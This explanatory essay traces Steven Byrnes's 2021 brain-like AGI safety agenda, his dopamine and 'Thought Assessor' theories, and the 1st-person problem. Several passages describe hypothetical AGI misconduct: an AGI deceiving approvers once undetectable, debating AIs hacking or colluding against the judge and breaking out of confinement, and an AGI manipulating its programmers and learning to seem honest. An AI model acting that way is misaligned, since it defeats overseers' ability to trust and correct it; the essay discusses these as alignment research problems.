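# Steven Byrnes's 2021 "Research agenda update" and what became of its plans

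## What the August 2021 post was, and what Byrnes had already set aside

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher in Boston and a physicist by training. He works on technical alignment, the problem of building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the motivations its designers intended. By AGI he means a system that can learn, plan and invent across all domains, as people and societies do. He does not count today's language models as AGI. He studies the human brain because he expects someone will eventually build an AGI that learns the way the brain does, and he would like a safe design to exist first.

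From 2019, Byrnes blogged about AI safety as a hobby, fitting it around his job and children and posting much of it on the discussion forum LessWrong. He went full-time in March 2021. When he announced the move, he said he had a one-year grant thanks to Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all the money goes. Byrnes planned to study in depth the current thinking about which algorithm the brain runs, and to apply what he learned to AI safety. In August 2021 he posted a short work plan titled "Research agenda update".

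### The working assumption

The plan depends on Byrnes's view that the brain has two parts. He thinks the first, most of the telencephalon (the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and some of the basal ganglia), starts with a learning algorithm and contents no more informative than random numbers. It finds patterns in sensory input and muscle activity, then patterns among those patterns, and over the years builds a world-model, the store of concepts and predictions a person uses to plan. He calls this learning from scratch. The second part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs circuits that evolution mostly fixed in advance. These circuits steer the learning part towards useful things by making pain bad, and food good when one is hungry.

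Engineers call this kind of arrangement model-based reinforcement learning. An agent learns a predictive model of the world and chooses the plans that it expects to bring reward. In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would write the reward function, which plays the role of the innate circuits, and the machine would learn the rest. One difficulty is that the machine's world-model is a vast collection of unlabelled entries, so no line of code marks which of them stand for "human" or "deception". Another is that nobody knows what to write in the reward function. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes warns that the wrong code there would produce an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare.

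Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about learning from scratch. By Byrnes's rough count of opinion, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him, at least about the cortex. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably object strongly, since they think evolution gave the cortex specialised innate modules. If they are right, much of the plan's reasoning about brains needs redoing, though an engineer could still build a machine that learns from scratch.

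In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post of his later series, Byrnes calls an AGI "brain-like" if it uses the same main algorithmic ingredients as human intelligence, whether its makers copied them from the brain or discovered them independently. It need not simulate neurons or be conscious. It could also lack a sense of smell or most of a spinal cord, since intelligent people have lived without them. Byrnes expects its motivations to be radically nonhuman by default, because programmers can put whatever they like in the reward function.

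He treats all this as a bet. In the same post he divides possible AGIs into brain-like ones, "prosaic" ones that continue today's neural networks, and everything else, and he thinks each is likely enough to deserve safety research. He puts the chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his work to be very relevant at far above 50%. He thinks scaling up a then-current model with no new ideas would "probably not" produce AGI, but he concedes that if prosaic AGI were about five years away, hardly anyone would need to think about the brain-like kind.

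### The plan of 6 August 2021

LessWrong's *Research Agendas*, the forum's index of such plans, lists the post under 6 August 2021 as a seven-minute read. Byrnes worked backwards in it. He first named intermediate problems whose solution would help people control an AGI, and then the reading and research he could start on straight away to get closer to solving them. Put in one list, the six problems and three immediate tasks are:

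1. The 1st-person problem: turn labelled examples of other people's conduct into an AI's attitude to its own conduct.
2. The meta-problem of consciousness: explain, in terms of brain algorithms, why people declare themselves conscious and find the fact so puzzling.
3. The meta-problem of suffering: explain in the same way why people talk about suffering, as a step towards telling which algorithms suffer.
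4. The "API of the telencephalon" (an API is the set of channels through which one program can control another): find the signals by which the brainstem steers the parts that learn.
5. Social instincts: understand the innate drives behind compassion, norm-following and the like well enough to write them as code.
6. Learned world-models with hardcoded pieces: let programmers fix a few concepts, "human" above all, inside a world-model that the machine otherwise learns for itself.
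7. Immediate task: read the field called consciousness studies, chiefly for help with the 1st-person problem.
8. Immediate task: firm up his theory that the chemical messenger dopamine trains parts of the telencephalon by supervised learning, that is, by correction against a known answer, and read about the autonomic nervous system, with which those parts are closely involved.
9. Immediate task: study further control signals from brainstem to telencephalon, among them acetylcholine, serotonin and norepinephrine.

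Byrnes already had a rough theory of why people talk about consciousness, and he put the topic low on his list. He thought he would probably work on suffering soon, because it is closely tied to motivation, and an AGI's motivation was his main concern. He gave social instincts a single line, which referred readers to an earlier post. He wanted to build on his theory of dopamine at once, but feared basing one idiosyncratic speculation on another, so he resolved to keep questioning experts and looking for evidence until he felt surer of the theory.

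Byrnes had been in the job for five months when he wrote the post, which he called "forward-looking". Readers often describe it as a look back over a year's work, and the word "update" in its title can mislead them. He asked readers to tell him if he had his priorities wrong, and said this was "the whole reason this post exists". The post has 40 comments, according to the index. His annual reviews are separate posts, including one that the index dates to 14 December 2022.

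Five months after publication, Byrnes added a note at the top of the post. He wrote that he should have been clearer that the post mainly covered the part of his agenda that involved learning neuroscience, and that his real goal was to design safe and beneficial AGI. He also said he had spent "the great majority" of his time since August on things other than making progress on the list. The post is therefore good evidence of what he thought worth knowing in the summer of 2021, but not of what he did next.

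### What he had ruled out by April

The August list omits several well-known approaches to AI safety without giving reasons. Byrnes had discussed most of them in a much longer survey from April 2021, "Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001". He had been setting aside at least one day a week to work on the whole problem, and after some sessions of despair in front of a blank screen, he decided to write down what he thought of every approach he knew. He warned readers to be especially wary of trusting his judgement in this survey. His verdicts all concern the brain-like agent described above, which learns by reinforcement and keeps learning while it runs.

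One approach Byrnes had set aside was human approval, in which a programmer presses a button to reward the AGI whenever it behaves well. He compared the likely result to a person who helps others because he enjoys the praise, and who avoids deceiving them because he dreads getting caught. Such a person is reliable until he thinks of a deception that nobody could detect, and a clever enough AGI will think of one. Approval could still work if the programmers could see the AGI's reasons and reward it only for doing the right thing for the right reason, but Byrnes knew of no way to get that much transparency, so he spent no time on approval signals.

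Debate is a proposal in which two AIs argue against each other and a judge decides who has won. Byrnes expected that rewarding the AIs for winning would make them want to win by any means, including hacking the opponent, hacking the judge and breaking out of the computer that confines them. He doubted that two equally capable debaters would keep each other in check, as supporters can argue. Each debater keeps having new ideas, so one may carry out a plan that takes the other by surprise, and in computer security attackers have usually had the advantage over defenders. The debaters' goals may also not be exact opposites. If both end up wanting the signal that registers a win, rather than the win itself, they have reason to tamper with the judge together. The argument from surprise is strongest against agents that learn as they go and much weaker against a model that stops learning before the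 debate starts, while the argument from collusion applies to both.

Byrnes based his case against amplification on his experience in many engineering teams. Amplification, like the wider idea of factored cognition, means splitting a hard question into small ones, giving these to many workers (people or AIs) and assembling the answers. Byrnes granted that ten people can design a more complex device than one, but said they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings largely overlap. In his last job he both sketched algorithms and read the data sheets for lasers and chips, because the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm. He argued that the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced by a hundred who each had a tenth of the time. He conceded that even the keenest advocates of factored cognition claim only that it might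 work. His argument was a reason to spend his own time elsewhere, but it falls well short of a refutation.

He was also unhappy with a tower of AGIs in which each supervises a slightly smarter one above it. He didn't know how they would read each other's thoughts or what would be at the bottom, and he worried that human intentions would be distorted on the way up. Having a machine imitate a trusted human looked safer to him. But the machine would need something like human social instincts built in to imitate people well in unfamiliar situations, and once researchers understood those instincts, they might not need the machine to imitate anyone.

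Byrnes most regretted giving up tool AI. A tool AI here means a system that learns only by self-supervised learning, predicting missing or future parts of its data as a language model predicts the next word, and that pursues no goals of its own. He had spent a month or two enamoured of the idea a couple of years earlier, but came to think that such a system could not be competent enough. Some answers simply jump to mind, he wrote, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could produce those without any reward. Answering a harder question requires breaking it into parts, trying things, and noticing and abandoning dead ends. Byrnes saw this as much like learning to win a video game, and so as a job for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning makes a system that pursues goals, which brings back the control problem. He was not certain of this. Someone had argued the other side to him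 a couple of weeks before and left him mostly confused.

Byrnes ended the survey by judging that two end-to-end paths, both of which he had argued for in it, had the fewest missing pieces. In the first, programmers would teach an AGI the concept of being helpful and make it want to be helpful, with a built-in caution that stops it from acting whenever its motives conflict. In the second, they would work out the algorithms behind human social instincts and build an edited version into the machine, with jealousy switched off, for instance. In 2022 he named these paths "Controlled AGI", in which designers install chosen goals directly, and "Social-instinct AGI", in which they build in innate drives modelled on human ones. He was still working with the same pair at the end of 2025, but by then he regarded them as two points on a spectrum and thought that both had severe, perhaps insoluble, problems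 (*My AGI safety research*, 2025).

### Reinforcement learning and hard questions, five years on

Byrnes's verdict on tool AI has been tested more thoroughly than the others. He defended it again in August 2021, in the comments under his plan, against the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy had in mind an AI that predicts what a human might do and picks from the better of those actions. Byrnes objected that it would stall long before unsafe AGIs did, because inventing a new way to think about a problem means trying mental moves that the AI has never seen a human make. Kosoy replied that the AI could use any action it confidently predicts a human could take, whether or not it had seen a human take it, and that at first it only had to be more capable than humans.

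Since then language models have developed in the direction Byrnes thought necessary. Developers still begin with self-supervised learning on text, but they now add reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons at length and training rewards reasoning that reaches correct answers. Such models are now used in research mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February challenge in which entrants had a week to solve ten research-level questions with their models. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, settling a problem in discrete geometry that had been open for 80 years.

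This fits the 2021 claim. The systems that answer very hard questions were trained with reinforcement learning, and they do the things Byrnes listed, such as splitting up a problem and abandoning dead ends. But these successes don't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because they include no comparison with an equally large model trained only on prediction and given the same problems.

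There is also some tension with Byrnes's current views. In the 2026 revision of his series, he writes that the capabilities of language models come "overwhelmingly from imitation learning", the stage where they learn to continue human text. If that stage also supplied most of the ability behind the new proofs, prediction goes much further with hard questions than he allowed in 2021. If reinforcement learning supplied it, his 2021 claim still holds, but he has since underrated what reinforcement learning can do. He also holds that language models, unlike societies, cannot really figure things out beyond the range of human examples. That has become harder to maintain, since in 80 years nobody had written a disproof of the unit distance conjecture for a model to imitate. He could answer that the disproof built on existing human mathematics, and that he means something closer to inventing language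 and science from nothing.

In December 2025 Byrnes gave two reasons for not working on language models. His "diplomatic" reason was that nobody yet knows what form AGI will take, so researchers should spread their bets, and few were preparing for the brain-like case. His undiplomatic reason was a guess that training of the language-model type will plateau before it reaches AGI, though he admitted that no plateau had appeared. The mathematics of 2026 does not refute this guess, because his standard for AGI includes tasks such as founding a company and growing it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Proving a theorem is a narrower task, and a computer can check the result. But he gave no date and allowed for ever more amazing tools along the way, so very little short of an actual AGI could prove him wrong. A year of rapid progress has made his guess less likely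 to be right. It has also given more weight to his old concession that prosaic AGI within five years or so would leave researchers in brain-like safety with almost nothing to do.

### The series that took the plan's place

Byrnes wrote in his review of 2022 that, while drafting a technical post late in 2021, he realised its subject was a detail that depended on many beliefs and terms no one else would understand. He began a background section, which grew into "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", a series of 15 posts about as long as a 300-page book. The series took up nearly all his working time until May 2022. The first seven posts introduce the problem and the neuroscience. The other eight apply that neuroscience to safety, and the last sets out seven open problems for other researchers to work on.

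The series reorganised and re-explained almost everything Byrnes had thought since 2019. It was not a report on the August plan, and any problem from the August list that it takes up is there because it belonged in a general account. The series replaced his earlier writing as the place to find his views. He later added a line to the April survey saying that the series supersedes most of the survey, or at least explains it better.

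Byrnes has kept the series up to date, making large rounds of edits in July 2024 and January 2026. In 2025 he also posted it as a 200-page PDF on a preprint server, because several people had told him they wanted to cite it but couldn't or wouldn't cite blog posts. In the 2026 revision he added an eighth open problem, the design of reward functions. He argues that reinforcement learning researchers have always cared far more about how to maximise a reward than about what the reward should be. He gives the problem four stars out of five for priority, or five if the work is aimed squarely at alignment. He hopes it will connect with the attempt to reverse-engineer human social instincts, since the field doesn't yet have the theoretical language to explain how those instincts produce their effects.

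## How innate circuits steer a brain that learns

When Byrnes began studying the brain, he assumed that its innate circuits steer the learning parts with a single number, reward, which rises when things go well. He changed his mind after reading about the anatomy, because the brainstem and hypothalamus send several other kinds of signal to the telencephalon. Working out what all these signals do became the "API of the telencephalon" problem in his August 2021 plan. Steering is difficult because concepts form during life, in neurons that differ from person to person, so no gene can specify a wire from the innate circuits to the neurons that will later represent "golf".

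Still, the innate circuits have their own sources of information. The midbrain processes sights and sounds separately from the cortex, and mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects birds and connects directly to one that makes them run away. Signals of pain, taste and hunger also reach the brainstem. It can therefore detect some outcomes without access to the thoughts that led to them.

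In June 2021, in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes sorted the brain's brief bursts and dips of dopamine into three kinds, which he compared to the marks a teacher might put on a test. An overall grade corresponds to ordinary reward, which reflects how well life is going. Separate grades for each page correspond to rewards that each reach only one circuit. Written-in correct answers correspond to supervised learning, which is much faster because each correction shows what to do differently. Byrnes drew one idea for AI safety from the separate grades and another from the correct answers.

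### Separate rewards for separate parts

A young songbird learns its song by trial and error, while an innate circuit evaluates how each attempt sounds. If good singing brought reward to the whole brain, a bird that sang badly would find practice unrewarding and give up, although it needs practice most. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes solves this with two rewards. The part of the brain that controls the voice gets more reward the better the song sounds, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the song sounds bad. He points to recordings from 2016 in which fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in one midbrain area reached the singing circuits, and those few carried the signals about song errors. The recordings are good evidence that the singing circuits get their own reward signal, but they don't show that bad singing makes practice more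 rewarding.

Perception needs its own training signal for another reason. Byrnes imagines a camper called Ned who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If the fright adjusted every connection in Ned's brain to make such frights rarer, he would become less keen on camping, which is reasonable, but he would also learn to keep his eyes shut when he heard scuttling, and his visual system would get worse at recognising spiders.

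Byrnes applied the same reasoning to an AGI that is trying to invent a better solar panel. One part works on designs and another chooses what to say to its programmers. If both learn from the same reward, the second part may manipulate the programmers into letting the work continue. Byrnes would give it a separate reward for clear and honest communication, but he had no specific plan for how. The proposal leaves open who would judge honesty. If a human listener does, the reward has the same weakness as the approval buttons Byrnes had already rejected. He also conceded that parts with different goals might trick or hack one another. He hoped to install good motives before the planning part became capable of that, and called the dangerous gap between the two the "Fraught Valley".

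The title is a response to *Reward Is Enough*, a paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of the AI company DeepMind. Byrnes said the paper left him "kinda confused". If its claim is that one reward can train every part of a mind within a lifetime, he thinks brains are a counterexample. He has little to disagree with if a system with many training signals still counts as reinforcement learning.

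### How dopamine could teach a mouth to water

The standard theory of dopamine concerns reward. In the 1980s and 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. Unexpected juice produced a burst of activity. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the burst came at the light instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, activity dipped. Peter Dayan and Read Montague saw that this matched the error signal in temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method for estimating future reward:

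δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ − Vₜ₋₁

δₜ is the error at moment t, rₜ is the reward at that moment, Vₜ is the current estimate of all the reward still to come, and Vₜ₋₁ is the estimate from a moment earlier. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Byrnes leaves it out for simplicity, which is the same as setting it to 1. A positive error means that things are going better than expected, so the learner raises its earlier estimate. The error doesn't show what the animal should have done instead.

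For some bodily reactions the brainstem can supply that hint. If something hits an animal in the face, the animal should have flinched a moment earlier. If food lands in a dry mouth, it should already have been salivating. Byrnes proposed that areas such as the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex contain dozens of small zones, one for each reaction, and that each zone gets its own dopamine signal. The textbook rule for a simple supervised predictor is:

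p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Δwᵢ = α(s − p)xᵢ

Each xᵢ is the activity of one context signal, such as a sound, a sight or a thought, and wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the zone. The zone's prediction is p, and the correct output, s, arrives from the brainstem a fraction of a second later. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and Δwᵢ is the resulting change in wᵢ. Byrnes leaves open whether dopamine carries s itself or something closely related, such as the error s − p.

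In an example with invented numbers, a bell rings just before food arrives. The bell is the only context signal, with x = 1. Full salivation is s = 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the connection starts at zero.

| Pairing of bell and food | Prediction p | Error s − p | Connection w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 |

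By the fifth ring, the animal salivates at nearly full strength before food appears. If a lamp also comes to predict warmth, and food and warmth have brought equal reward, a single estimate of future reward is the same for both cues, say 0.9, and gives the brainstem no basis for choosing between them. The salivation predictor gives 0.94 for the bell and 0 for the lamp. The brainstem can combine these predictions with its hunger signal to favour the bell when the animal is hungry and stop favouring it after a meal, with no new learning. A reward learner could also take hunger as an input, but it would need to experience the bell both when hungry and when full before its estimates differed.

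Byrnes thought that plans work like the bell. When someone considers going to a restaurant, that thought is among the context signals, and the predictors respond to it with a list of dozens of numbers, such as how much to salivate and how much to raise the heart rate. The brainstem and hypothalamus can use this list, which he called an "auxiliary data vector", to judge the plan without decoding the thought. He gave the example of the Iowa gambling task, in which people choose between decks of cards, some of which are losing decks, while experimenters measure how much they sweat. On his reading, the sweat response shows a predictor gradually learning which choice is bad, until its signal is clear enough to guide the decision.

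This led to his second safety idea, interpretability and steering through supervised learning. Like the brainstem, the programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to steer a learner whose thoughts they can't read. They could train extra outputs to predict something they care about, such as whether a plan involves deception, and feed those outputs into the reward. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes warns that the AGI's world-model might have millions of entries and would keep changing as the AGI ran. Training an output finds the relevant entries without anyone inspecting the model by hand, and the output can adjust as they change, but only while someone keeps supplying correct answers. Programmers have no detector for deception comparable to the brainstem's detector for food in the mouth. In June 2021 Byrnes didn't know where the correct answers would come from. In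 August he thought the idea most promising if someone could also solve the 1st-person problem, which would let programmers use labelled examples of other people's deception.

### The reading he set himself

Byrnes wanted to use this theory to explain suffering, motivation and social instincts, so an error in it would have affected those explanations too. This made him especially wary of piling speculation on speculation, which slowed his work on the theory. He wanted to study the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and digestion, and the somatic marker hypothesis, associated with the neurologist Antonio Damasio. The hypothesis holds that bodily reactions learned from past outcomes help people choose between options, and Byrnes felt he had indirectly arrived at something close to it.

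Beyond dopamine, he had written a little about acetylcholine, which he thought mainly sets how fast a circuit learns. He had a hunch that it also helps different areas of the cortex to specialise, which might make a brain-like AGI easier to inspect. He knew "pretty much nothing" about serotonin, norepinephrine and the brain's opioids. He was unsure whether the cortex could learn to control movement from scratch.

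### From the plan to Thought Assessors

The neuroscience half of the 2022 series reworked this material into an ordered sequence. Post 2 argues that part of the brain learns from scratch, and Post 3, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain on that basis. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the telencephalon and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

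*The short-term predictor*, the fourth post, generalises the salivation circuit. A predictor takes in any number of context signals and learns to output what its supervisor signal will be a fraction of a second later. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum contains about 300,000 of these. In his account, they make up for delays in the nervous system by learning to predict signals and send them early.

The fifth post adds the "long-term predictor", a short-term predictor whose output can loop back and serve as its own supervisor. Most of the time the Steering Subsystem gets no evidence about whether, say, salivation is appropriate, so it returns the prediction as the correct answer. While nothing changes, there is no error and no learning. When food arrives, or fails to arrive for too long, the Steering Subsystem overrides the prediction and sends a real correction. The predictor therefore learns to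 anticipate the next override, even one that is minutes away, without having to work backwards a fraction of a second at a time over thousands of meals. The idea "I'm getting lunch" stays active from the bus ride to the first bite, so a single lunch can be enough to link the idea to the food.

Byrnes reversed part of his earlier position with this circuit. In 2021 he argued that no part of the brain does TD learning, and that the brain predicts only the next moment's reward. He later wrote of that proposal, "I don't even remember why I ever believed that." He now describes the long-term predictor as a hybrid of TD and supervised learning.

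One long-term predictor in the series predicts "valence", the brain's signal of whether a thought is good or bad, all things considered. A cold person who thinks of a sweater upstairs keeps climbing the stairs because the prediction stays positive until the sweater is on and real warmth overrides the prediction. Byrnes thinks the brain comes closer to predicting only the next override than to predicting the sum of all future rewards, which is what value means in standard reinforcement learning. His evidence is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. He admits that a more complicated reward function could produce the same result under the standard definition.

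He calls the predictors collectively the "Thought Assessors". The cortex produces a thought, the Thought Assessors score it for valence and for dozens or hundreds of bodily reactions, and the Steering Subsystem combines the scores with its own information. If the result is good, the thought continues and leads to action; otherwise, another thought replaces it. The scores make up the "scorecard", his new name for the auxiliary data vector of 2021. Byrnes left rewards for single circuits out of the series for brevity, so his main account of the brain omits the biology behind *Reward Is Not Enough*.

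### Evidence, objections and corrections

Byrnes's case for learning from scratch starts with the brain's storage capacity. The brain can hold something like 10,000 times as much information as the genome, so experience must supply nearly all of what an adult knows. Evolution could therefore have written only a limited amount into the cortex, but even a small innate share could matter a great deal. A reader of *The short-term predictor* raised this point, giving the example of newborn opossums, which climb into the mother's pouch and latch on to a teat after less than two weeks of gestation. Byrnes thought the brainstem could manage that alone, perhaps by following a smell and turning at random when blocked. He cited a 1982 finding that infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally. The finding is suggestive, but the surgery left in place other parts of what he calls the Learning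 Subsystem. He added that the wider lessons of the series would hold even if evolution did preset a few connections, because the learning algorithm would still need supervision.

Scientists' opinions of Byrnes's view tend to follow what they already believed. He names George Ellis and Mark Solms's book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017) as the closest match to it, and expects the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum to reject it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his two-part picture a "remarkable synthesis". Its author already held part of this view, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals for the cortex.

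Byrnes has several pieces of evidence for dopamine as a supervisor. In a 1967 experiment, stimulating different parts of the amygdala in anaesthetised cats produced different reactions, including sniffing, licking and salivation. A 2014 review by Lammel and colleagues describes unusual dopamine neurons that project to roughly the areas he had in mind. In 2020 Verharen and colleagues identified five areas that receive extra dopamine when something unpleasant happens, and four of them were on his list. The extra dopamine makes sense if it trains an animal to freeze or raise its heart rate. The cat experiment shows only that the zones exist, which Byrnes considers uncontroversial. The theory also requires each zone to get its own dopamine signal, and he has found no strong evidence for that.

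Other neuroscientists explain such signals differently. Schultz, Stauffer and Lak (2017), in *The phasic dopamine signal maturing*, argue that bursts at punishments reflect the physical impact of the stimulus, not its unpleasantness. If they are right, the bursts aren't corrections for a missed flinch, and strong stimuli that call for no defensive reaction should still produce them. An experiment could test this. Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, reviews evidence that even fast dopamine changes convey motivation and promote movement, so a burst may not be a teaching signal. Byrnes had suggested in 2021 that dopamine during movement might reward individual motor circuits for speed and efficiency. Schultz, in *What does dopamine do?*, attributes the slower changes that accompany movement to general arousal.

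Byrnes said that nearly any correlation between a dopamine neuron and behaviour would probably fit his theory. A reader objected that this doesn't support the theory, since a model that fits every recording predicts little. The fifth of the unpleasant-event areas illustrates the worry, because Byrnes explains it with a separate reward for noticing danger. But his theory makes at least one specific prediction. Dopamine that reaches a circuit that has just been silent should make it more active in similar situations later if the circuit is supervised, and less active if it is trained by reward.

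Byrnes has withdrawn much of the detail. In January 2023 he added a warning of "important errors" to *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, and he later commented that practically all its neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong. He stands by its arguments for why a brain would benefit from supervised learning and from more than one reward. In July 2024 he revised the anatomy in the series too. He now places most Thought Assessors in the striatum and related structures, including part of the amygdala, and gives the cortex a much smaller share than in 2021. He also deleted most of his discussion of dopamine's diversity after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that there was another explanation for one study he had relied on. In the July 2024 text of *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, he admits that one of his examples, a boy cured of his fear of heights by standing on a ladder,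 feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation". The example is still in the 2026 text, but he has removed that caveat. In June 2026 he added a reference to a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues as probably the closest match to his views in the literature, though far from a perfect one.

At the end of 2022, after the first of these corrections, Byrnes wrote that none of his mistakes had important consequences for AGI safety, and that nearly all were in areas he had flagged as speculative. That is fair for the two ideas in this section, because programmers can give an AGI several rewards or train extra outputs whether or not the amygdala works that way. But if his conclusions hold after so many changes to the neuroscience, the neuroscience can't have supported them much. Anatomical errors mattered more in his search for the circuits behind human social drives, where they would lead him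 to the wrong cells.

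## Tying an AI's goals to concepts it has learned for itself

To train an extra output that detects deception, programmers have to show the machine examples of deception. These are easy to find, but nearly all of them show people deceiving other people, and the programmers care about what the machine does. Byrnes called this the 1st-person problem. This problem and another item in his August 2021 plan, learned world-models with hardcoded pieces, both arise because the entries in the machine's world-model are unlabelled.

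### When the examples are about someone else

Suppose an AGI watches a video in which Alice deceives Bob, and a programmer labels the scene as deception and marks it as bad. The AGI is thinking about Alice at that moment, so the training changes its attitude to what Alice is doing. The programmer wanted it to recoil from the thought "I am deceiving Bob". In August 2021, Byrnes didn't know how to use such a video to produce that reaction.

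Programmers could instead let the AGI act and label what it does. But they could mark deception as bad only when they caught it. Like approval buttons, such labels also can't separate being dishonest from getting caught, as Byrnes notes in Post 14 of the 2022 series, which covers Controlled AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he argues that an AGI will learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across.

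One reader of the August plan asked why there was a problem, since an AGI that understands deception in others and learns that it resembles them might conclude that its own deception is bad too. Byrnes replied that an AGI can believe, without contradiction, that deceiving Bob is bad when Alice does it and good when the AGI does it. The reader recalled experiments in which animals, perhaps crows, had put themselves in another animal's place, and wondered whether any capable mind would learn to do so. Byrnes answered that understanding another's position is different from changing one's own goals because of it. For example, he could see things from the point of view of a spider that wants to eat flies without wanting to eat one himself. The reader accepted this distinction.

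The spider example shows that logic alone doesn't carry an attitude over from others to oneself. A particular machine might still generalise that way, and a model of motivation that Byrnes proposed in 2023 implies that it partly would. In that model, the value of a thought is roughly a weighted sum of the values of its parts:

V = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is the learned value of one concept in the thought, and aᵢ is that concept's share of the thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the videos lower the value of "deceiving" from 0 to −6, and that this concept makes up a third of each thought. The values of "Alice is deceiving Bob" and "I am deceiving Bob" then both fall by 2. The AGI would find its own deceptions somewhat unappealing, but a large enough benefit would outweigh the penalty. It would also object just as much to other people's deceptions. Byrnes wanted an AGI that never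 deceives anyone but doesn't intervene when one bystander deceives another. To get that, the programmers would first have to find a separate entry for "my deceiving someone" and then apply the penalty to it.

In Post 14, Byrnes defends this double standard. He wants early AGIs to treat harm they cause as much worse than harm that merely happens, because such an AGI would tend to do nothing when in doubt. He concedes that the same attitude in people leads to blame avoidance and competing for credit.

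A reader of Post 14 suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of itself under a name such as "AI Joe", and teaching it that it is Joe. This supplies the missing link to the self. But in the reader's version, the AGI tries to act so that people watching Joe would call Joe honest, and an undetected lie meets that standard. In 2021, another reader pointed out that researchers studying "knowledge neurons" had located and altered a piece of knowledge inside a language model. The reader thought finding a machine's concept of itself might not be too hard either.

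Byrnes's own idea, in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), also relies on editing. The post concludes an eight-part series that he wrote partly to work on the 1st-person problem. While the AGI watches Alice help Bob, programmers would look inside it for a structure that means "X is helping Y", with Alice as X and Bob as Y. They would then replace Alice with the AGI's concept of itself and Bob with its supervisor, and give the resulting thought a high value. The proposal assumes that the AGI pictures itself much as people ordinarily picture themselves, as an inner agent that wants and decides things. It also needs tools for reading a network's internal activity (interpretability tools) that are good enough to find the structure and change only the intended parts. Byrnes still uses the name "first-person problem" in the January 2026 text of Post 14, where he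 writes that he has little hope his idea would work.

### A ready-made model of humans

Programmers might avoid the search for concepts by writing a few themselves. They could declare that the world contains things called humans, who pursue their goals imperfectly in specified ways, and then define the AGI's goals in terms of those humans.

Byrnes saw two ways for this to fail. The AGI might ignore the built-in model and work out a new one from scratch, understanding people the way it would understand a complicated machine. If the programmers had attached its concern for human welfare to the built-in model, that concern would no longer apply to actual people. Or the AGI might apply the built-in model too widely and sacrifice human welfare for the "welfare" of teddy bears.

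This is why Byrnes got little from value learning, in which an AI infers people's wishes from their actions. He imagined a robot watching someone soak lentils. In the robot's world-model, the scene is "Pattern 957823" and thousands of other unlabelled patterns. Before it can infer the cook's wishes, it needs a way to identify which patterns are a person's deliberate actions. Much of the literature seemed to him to assume that a programmer could write this in. His objection doesn't apply to a system whose designers specify what counts as a human action.

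One reader replied that engineers routinely combine hardcoded and learned parts, as in industrial robots and self-driving cars, and that Byrnes was following a fashion for learning everything. In a causal graph, a diagram of how variables affect one another, a programmer can write some of the relationships by hand and let a machine learn the rest. Byrnes took this to mean a huge network with one node per concept, and objected that an AGI would have to add its own nodes. If the programmer supplied one for "infinite series", the AGI might build a richer one and stop using the original. The reader answered that Byrnes had misunderstood, because each node in these designs stands for a large chunk of the world's state, and the learned detail is inside the functions that connect the nodes. The reader concluded that a programmer can therefore change how the AGI plans without decoding anything it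 has learned.

That answer addresses Byrnes's complaint about scale but doesn't solve his problem. A goal about human welfare still requires a way to identify humans, and in these designs that knowledge is inside functions nobody can read. Byrnes had tried to read the reader's own posts on the method six months earlier and found them confusing, and they were still on his to-do list.

In the 2022 series, Byrnes proposed that researchers build a large "reference world-model" that people can read, then look for matches between its entries and the AGI's. This replaced the earlier idea of putting human-written concepts inside the AGI. Post 14 gives the example of Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge with hundreds of thousands of concepts that people have labelled by hand. Post 15 suggests building a large, open reference world-model as a project for other researchers. Byrnes expects the matches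 to be fuzzy, with many gaps. He takes some hope from software that learns to translate between two languages without example translations, which suggests that concepts can be matched by how they relate to one another.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more hopeful, because he expects an AGI to form many of the same concepts that people do. He gives the example of daytime. Light readings taken all over a neighbourhood rise and fall together, so any good learner will find it useful to have one concept that summarises them. Byrnes objects that an AGI will have to judge technologies that change the world, and that different concepts may be useful in the changed world. Wentworth's account explains why an AGI would probably have a concept of daytime, but it is less helpful for predicting what "flourishing" will mean to the AGI after such a change.

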